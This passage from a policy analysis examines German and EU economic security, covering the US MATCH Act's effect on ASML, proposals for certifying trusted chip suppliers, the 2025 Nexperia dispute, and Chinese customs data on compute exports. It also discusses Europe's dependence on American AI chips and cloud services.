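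*ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reports the argument of Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of its own machines. The mechanism is plausible, though Dassen has an obvious interest in making this argument. A Chinese factory that cannot buy from ASML has to buy from a Chinese manufacturer, even if its first machines are poor, and the manufacturer earns money and learns from its customers' complaints.

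The evidence on the controls' effect is mixed so far. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone whose processor the Chinese foundry SMIC had made with older lithography machines, and the chip was more advanced than many in Washington had thought possible. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, though it had not yet produced working chips. But DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. China was also pursuing self-reliance long before the controls, and in 2025 its authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20 after Washington had allowed its sale again. The controls seem to have slowed Chinese chipmakers while giving them more reason to catch up, and nobody can yet say which effect will be larger over ten or twenty years.

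The events of 2025 provide a stronger argument. Europe gets little security from giving up sales and risking retaliation if Washington later trades the policy for rare earths or a share of Nvidia's revenue. Reiners points out that the White House would also have discretion over how strictly it applies the MATCH Act. ASML could lose orders under one president and regain permission to sell after its customers have gone elsewhere.

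China could punish Europe in the meantime. Its 2025 rare-earth controls were a response to American measures but also hit European companies. Sjoerdsma noted in June that a Chinese decree provides for a list of foreign organisations that help carry out extraterritorial laws. If American law barred ASML from servicing a machine in China, the company could therefore face Chinese penalties for complying.

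Reiners adds that European governments do not share Washington's interest in holding back China's AI industry, and that Europe benefits when Chinese companies compete with American developers of closed AI models. If that is right, Germany's strategic interest in the controls is narrower than Medunić assumed. Germany would want to keep chips from military uses and dangerous customers, but would have no interest in maintaining a general American lead in AI.

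Medunić would reply that these controls hurt Germany whether or not it helps to write them. The Dutch experience supports him up to a point. Washington bypassed the Dutch government to regulate ASML's older machines in 2023, and in December 2024 it exempted the Netherlands from its widened foreign direct product rule because of the Dutch controls. But less than two years later the Dutch were the main target of the MATCH Act, even though they had gone further than almost any other ally. Their cooperation had given them some influence over the Commerce Department but very little over Congress.

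The Netherlands would not satisfy the bill even if it controlled every machine that the United States lists, because the bill requires a presumption of refusal for whole countries. Dutch and EU policy treats all countries alike in principle and judges each licence application on its merits. The conditional licences in Medunić's plan would also conflict with the bill, because they assume that some Chinese customers should be able to buy.

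## Economic security, chip supply and the trade in compute, 2025 to 2026

Germany depends on imported chips as much as it depends on selling machines abroad. From 2025 DGAP's researchers wrote more about this dependence on imports as part of economic security, meaning policy to protect an economy from coercion, risky dependencies and the loss of sensitive technology. Filip Medunić proposed new structures for the German government and then a system for approving chip suppliers. Valentin Weber and Michael Laha studied China's exports of computing hardware and concluded that Europe has to compete with China in Southeast Asia.

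### The European strategy and the missing German one

The European Commission presented its first economic security strategy in June 2023. Its three pillars were to "promote" European competitiveness, "protect" the economy against risks, and "partner" with countries that share the EU's concerns. Member states still control most protective measures, such as investment screening. The Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin (GPPi, 2025) therefore argued that the EU could act effectively only if Germany, its largest economy, organised itself for the task.

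In *Strengthening EU economic security* (2025), issued with the EU's foreign policy chief on 3 December, the European Commission keeps the three pillars but promises to use existing instruments earlier and in combination. It names six priorities: supply chains, inbound investment, the defence and space industries, critical technologies, sensitive data and critical infrastructure. The Commission also wants governments and companies to accept some economic costs in return for lower risks. The document is a non-binding statement of policy, so its effect depends largely on later laws and on national governments.

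Germany's governing coalition under Friedrich Merz agreed in 2025 to write a national strategy as well. In *Germany Needs to Face the New Economic Reality*, Medunić (2025) wrote that it would be the first explicit strategy of this kind from an EU member state. He wanted it to cover the whole world and not become an extended China strategy. He also wanted the government to admit that security costs money, settle who pays, and set missions with deadlines, such as reaching a certain capacity in Germany to make chips for weapons or cars.

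In a paper that the Bundestag published in spring 2026, the government still described the economic security strategy as planned, and it appears not to have adopted one by early December 2026. The planned strategy has been confused with the similarly named *Nationale Wirtschaftsschutzstrategie* (2026) of the Bundesregierung, which the cabinet adopted on 18 March 2026. This is an Interior Ministry strategy for economic protection, which in German usage mainly means protecting companies from espionage and sabotage. An English headline in Table.Media's *Economic Security Strategy* (2026) called it an economic security strategy.

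### Medunić's advice of February 2025

In his DGAP memo of February 2025, eleven days before the federal election, Medunić advised Berlin on export controls and made four other proposals. The government has carried out those four only in part.

Medunić asked for an economic security committee of several ministries, coordinated by the Chancellery and possibly placed within a new national security council. Merz did create a national security council, which he chairs and whose members include the ministers of finance, defence and economic affairs (German Federal Government, *The National Security Council*). It can take final decisions unless the constitution or a federal law prevents this (German Federal Government, *Germany gets a National Security Council*). But it deals with every kind of security, not only economic security. At its first meeting, on 5 November 2025, it adopted a plan against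 sabotage and other hybrid threats, particularly from Russia (*Measures to counter hybrid threats* (2025)). In March 2026, GPPi (2026) still described the council as "under construction". The Commission's recommendation of December 2025 is closer to Medunić's idea, as it asks each member state to appoint a senior adviser to coordinate economic security across its government.

Medunić also wanted an instrument to identify strategic German industries that rely too heavily on a single foreign market. It would apply the same test to every country, so an industry selling 40 percent of its output to one country would be treated the same whether the buyer was China or the United States. The government would use the results mainly for analysis and negotiation, and would offer companies strong incentives to diversify only in severe cases. The Commission has since published a test for dependencies,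 but it covers Europe's imports, not its export markets.

Medunić was cautious about outbound investment screening, in which a government reviews its own companies' investments in sensitive technology abroad. The EU had just asked its members to monitor such investments for 18 months. He wanted Germany to staff this monitoring adequately and consider using the Bundesbank's investment data, but not to push for a particular result. Germany's latest plans concern inbound investment. In October 2026 the economy minister, Katherina Reiche, put forward a draft law to protect German business, particularly from Chinese influence, according to *Wirtschaftsministerium plant schärfere Investitionsprüfungen* (2026). In August she had announced clearer rules for foreign investors and said that Germany was open to investment but "not blind to dependencies" (Unternehmen-Heute's *Reiche will "strategischere"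 Außenwirtschaftspolitik*).

Finally, he proposed that government officials and senior managers from strategic industries meet every six months in tap-proof rooms. In *Strategien zur Wirtschaftssicherheit*, the German chambers of commerce (DIHK) also ask for early and continuous exchange. The protection strategy of March 2026 partly meets these requests. Table.Media reports that information used to flow in only one direction and that both sides are now to learn more about risks.

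### Sorting chips by their use

In his May 2026 brief, Medunić turned from government structures to chips. He cites an estimate by the German electronics industry association and the consultancy Strategy& that the chip shortages of 2021 to 2023 cost Germany at least €102 billion. The association had a reason to favor a high figure, because it used the study to argue for subsidies, but carmakers did have to stop production lines for lack of cheap parts.

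Until now, engineers have generally called a chip trustworthy if it does what its buyer expects and contains no hidden weaknesses. Medunić wants to judge the manufacturer too, and the laws and politics of the country it operates in. A flawless chip is of little use if a foreign government can stop its delivery. Because the same type of chip can go into a missile or a toaster, he does not divide chips into safe and unsafe ones. He sorts them by use into four categories:

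| Category | Uses | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defence and national security | Trusted supplier |
| 2 | Critical infrastructure, such as energy, health and transport | Trusted supplier |
| 3 | Industrial machinery and specialised equipment | Trusted sourcing |
| 4 | Consumer goods, including cars | Trusted sourcing |

A trusted supplier would need approval from a national authority before it could sell, and the approval would apply throughout the EU. Owners from the EU or trusted partner states must control the company completely, and its management and all production of the chips in question must be in the EU or those states. Under trusted sourcing, companies at each step of the supply chain document where a chip comes from, without needing advance approval. The final buyer can show the chip's origin with a hardware bill of materials, which lists a product's components and where they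 come from.

Suppose a German company makes a simple power-control chip in Dresden and has it packaged in China, for a total of 50 cents. If the chip is to go into an army radio, the company's ownership and management pass the test but the packaging does not, so the company has to move the packaging to Europe or a trusted partner state. If the chip then costs 70 cents, the defence ministry pays the 20-cent difference, which Medunić calls the resilience surcharge.

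A carmaker could still buy the 50-cent version, but if it chose the 70-cent one and could document the origin of the car's other chips, its customers might get a tax break. For electric company cars costing less than €100,000, Medunić suggests halving the taxable monthly benefit from 0.25 to 0.125 percent of the list price. On a €50,000 car, this would lower the driver's taxable income by €62.50 a month, saving someone with a 42 percent marginal tax rate about €315 a year. A modern car can contain more than a thousand chips, so an extra 20 cents for each would add a little over €200, once. At these invented prices, the tax saving would more than cover the surcharge. But the driver receives the saving and the carmaker pays the surcharge, so the scheme works only if the carmaker can sell more cars or charge more for them.

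Medunić also proposes lower vehicle tax and faster write-offs for machines with documented chips, mostly from 2028. He does not specify how many of a product's chips must qualify. If all must, a car could lose its tax break over a single cheap chip. If the threshold is low, carmakers could document the easy chips and keep using the risky ones. He considers certification unnecessary for trusted sourcing, but one of his tax breaks is for "certified" vehicles. Someone would have to check the documents before the tax office granted a tax break.

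Choosing trusted partner states is harder still. Medunić wants to base the choice partly on the Commission's five indicators of a high-risk dependency, not all of which have to be met. One is that a single third country or its companies control at least 60 percent of the EU's supply. The others are that the product matters to several sectors, that defence or critical technologies need it, that the country has already used dependencies as a weapon or threatened to, and that it is building excess capacity unrelated to market demand.

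These indicators measure how dangerous a dependency is, which is not quite the same as whether a government is trustworthy. Taiwan would exceed the 60 percent threshold for many advanced processors, although it has no record of threatening Europe. If the EU put Taiwan on the list for being friendly, a chip made there would count as trusted even though a Chinese blockade could stop its delivery. The EU therefore needs to assess concentration and political intentions separately.

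### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, makes billions of simple chips such as diodes and transistors, many of them for cars. It belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech, which the United States put on its Entity List in December 2024. Nexperia makes wafers in Hamburg and Manchester but packages about 70 percent of its products in China.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to gain power over Nexperia's major decisions, because it feared that the company's Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. A day earlier, the United States had extended its entity list to subsidiaries of listed companies, including Nexperia. Dutch court papers later showed that American officials had said in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace its chief executive to get an exemption. The Dutch government denied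 acting under American pressure.

China responded on 4 October by banning Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting finished chips. Within weeks Honda had reduced production in North America and Bosch was preparing to cut hours for German workers. China began to allow exports for civilian use after Trump and Xi met at the end of October, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. Nexperia's European and Chinese operations continued to fight over control and wafer supplies.

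The dispute is a good test of Medunić's proposal, although his brief does not discuss it. Nexperia would have failed his criteria on ownership, and even under a European owner it would have failed on packaging. A rule based only on where the wafers were processed would have treated the Hamburg chips as German. Medunić warns that EU customs rules on origin can mislead in this way.

The carmakers, however, fall into category 4, where the rules are weakest and would not have stopped them from buying Nexperia's chips. Documentation would still have helped, because the chips sit inside parts that carmakers buy from other companies, and many carmakers first had to find out where the chips were. Two of his smaller ideas would also have helped. Engineers could design circuits to accept chips from more than one manufacturer, which matters because testing a replacement chip for a car takes months.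 A carmaker could also pay another chipmaker a yearly fee to reserve a quantity for emergencies, though this would have helped little if that chipmaker also packaged its chips in China.

The Commission drew a similar lesson in December 2025, when it listed Europe's reliance on one foreign country for cheap, essential chips as a major risk. It wants to find other suppliers and increase production in Europe. A European government's decision set off the crisis, and neither the Commission's plan nor Medunić's addresses that. The Dutch government needed to know beforehand how quickly China could retaliate and which factories would stop. The confidential Europe-wide talks that Medunić had proposed eight months earlier might have provided that information.

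### What Chinese customs data show

In *Marginalizing Europe*, Weber and Laha (2026) argue that European policy concentrates on chip production at home, while China also wins markets abroad with the help of state aid. They cite an OECD finding that subsidies made up 8 percent of Chinese chip companies' revenues in 2024, compared with 4 percent for companies in European OECD countries.

The paper's own analysis uses Chinese customs data from 2021 to 2025 to measure trade in "compute", the hardware that supplies processing power. It covers four product codes: computers, computer parts, processors and memory chips. China's exports of these goods rose from CNY 1.17 trillion to CNY 1.603 trillion (about €206.5 billion). China still imported much more than it exported, but its deficit in these goods shrank from CNY 1.108 trillion to CNY 1.039 trillion.

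The brief's headline figure for export growth, 43.5 percent, is wrong. The totals give 37 percent, and the gains in the four categories, which add up to CNY 431 billion, confirm the lower figure. Part of the growth also reflects higher prices, since Weber and Laha note that the number of units rose more slowly than their value. (They also place Europe's largest chip cluster in Lower Saxony. It is in Saxony, around Dresden.)

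Weber and Laha looked at exports to 17 countries: the G7, the six largest economies of Southeast Asia, and Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa. Vietnam bought the most in 2025, at CNY 205 billion, followed by Malaysia with 97 billion, the United States with 54 billion and India with 53 billion. Weber and Laha conclude that Malaysia and Vietnam are probably already in China's technological "sphere of influence" and that India is moving towards it.

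The data are too incomplete to support so strong a conclusion. The other 13 countries each bought less than India, so the 17 countries in the sample together bought at most about CNY 1.1 trillion. Nearly a third of China's exports, and probably more, went to places outside the sample, which excludes Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan. Because Hong Kong is a major hub for Chinese chip exports, leaving it out makes it hard to tell where the goods ended up.

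The four codes also cover more than AI hardware, including keyboards, fans, office computers and memory for phones. Weber and Laha acknowledge that some of these goods have nothing to do with AI. They think the AI share has probably risen, but they cannot measure it.

Customs records also show where goods were shipped from, not who owns the factory. SK Hynix makes much of its working memory in Wuxi. Its South Korean competitor Samsung makes a large part of its flash memory in Xi'an and assembles about half of its phones in Vietnam, so some of the jump in memory exports to Vietnam in 2025 may be Samsung supplying itself. That trade depends on China's permission, as Nexperia's did, but it is poor evidence that Vietnam is adopting Chinese technology. Weber and Laha themselves believe that much of the hardware passes through Vietnam and Malaysia for minor processing and goes on to the United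 States, partly to avoid tariffs, which would mean that American demand drives the trade.

The German figures are less alarming than the brief's title suggests. China's surplus with Germany in these goods fell from about CNY 8.7 billion in 2021 to 2.7 billion in 2025. Chinese exports to Germany grew slightly, to CNY 16.1 billion, while German exports to China more than doubled, from 6.1 to 13.4 billion, almost entirely because of processors. This could change, since Chinese carmakers are replacing German chips with their own. BYD recently announced that it can supply all the key chips for its intelligent vehicles.

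Weber and Laha recommend that Europe tie Southeast Asia into its own supply network. They also want it to prioritise nearby regions, such as the Balkans and North Africa, for exports of European computing and AI technology, and to fund projects there soon instead of writing long strategies. The advice on Southeast Asia is reasonable even if the region is less dependent on China than they think, because Infineon and the Austrian company ams-Osram already have factories in Malaysia and Europe needs packaging plants outside China. It would help if the EU counted Malaysia as a trusted partner, but Weber and Laha's description of the country as part of China's sphere would make that harder.

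### Dependence on American compute

It is less clear what computing technology Europe would export. European companies are strong in chips for cars and power supplies and in chip-making machines, but none sells AI processors at close to Nvidia's scale. The European Court of Auditors found in April 2025 that the EU was very unlikely to reach its target of a 20 percent share of the world chip market by 2030, citing a Commission forecast of 11.7 percent. The research group Epoch AI estimated the same month that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, China 15 percent, and all other countries together about 10 percent.

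A European company that built an AI data centre in North Africa would therefore probably fill it with American chips. It might need an American licence to deliver them, which Washington could refuse. Weber and Laha warn against a system dominated by one country and the coercion this makes possible. They mean China, but the warning applies at least as well to American AI chips, a point they do not discuss.

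The same is true of cloud services, through which companies rent computing power. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70 percent of the European market in 2025, according to Synergy Research, a market research firm. The European Commission lists reliance on a single cloud provider and "kill switches" in digital services among its high-risk dependencies. It also objects to foreign export controls that reach European products. The Commission names no country, but its descriptions fit the United States better than China. *Souveränität ab Werk* ("Sovereignty ex works") (Südekum, 2026) mentions the throttling of Starlink, the American satellite internet service, in Ukraine alongside Chinese rental cars that listened in on the military.

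DGAP's researchers have moved in this direction, but they do not treat the two dependencies alike. *Merz's China Policy* (Adachi and Taguchi 2026), co-written by DGAP associate fellow Adachi, lists American demands, including the pressure over Greenland, among the limits on Germany's room for manoeuvre. Medunić wants rules that apply to every country, and he defines trust as sufficient confidence that a state will not use its laws for economic measures against Germany or the EU. It is doubtful that the United States meets that standard while Congress considers forcing US export controls on ASML. But Medunić names no trusted partner states and leaves the choice to Germany and other EU members with strong chip industries.

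Leaving the United States off the list would stop hospitals, power companies and armed forces from buying new chips from Nvidia, Intel or AMD, and for many uses there is no European replacement. Including it without conditions would mean the system guarded against Chinese pressure but ignored similar pressure from Washington. The EU could accept American suppliers and still require a second source wherever one exists, much as Medunić suggests for circuit design, though Europe does not yet have one for the most advanced AI chips.
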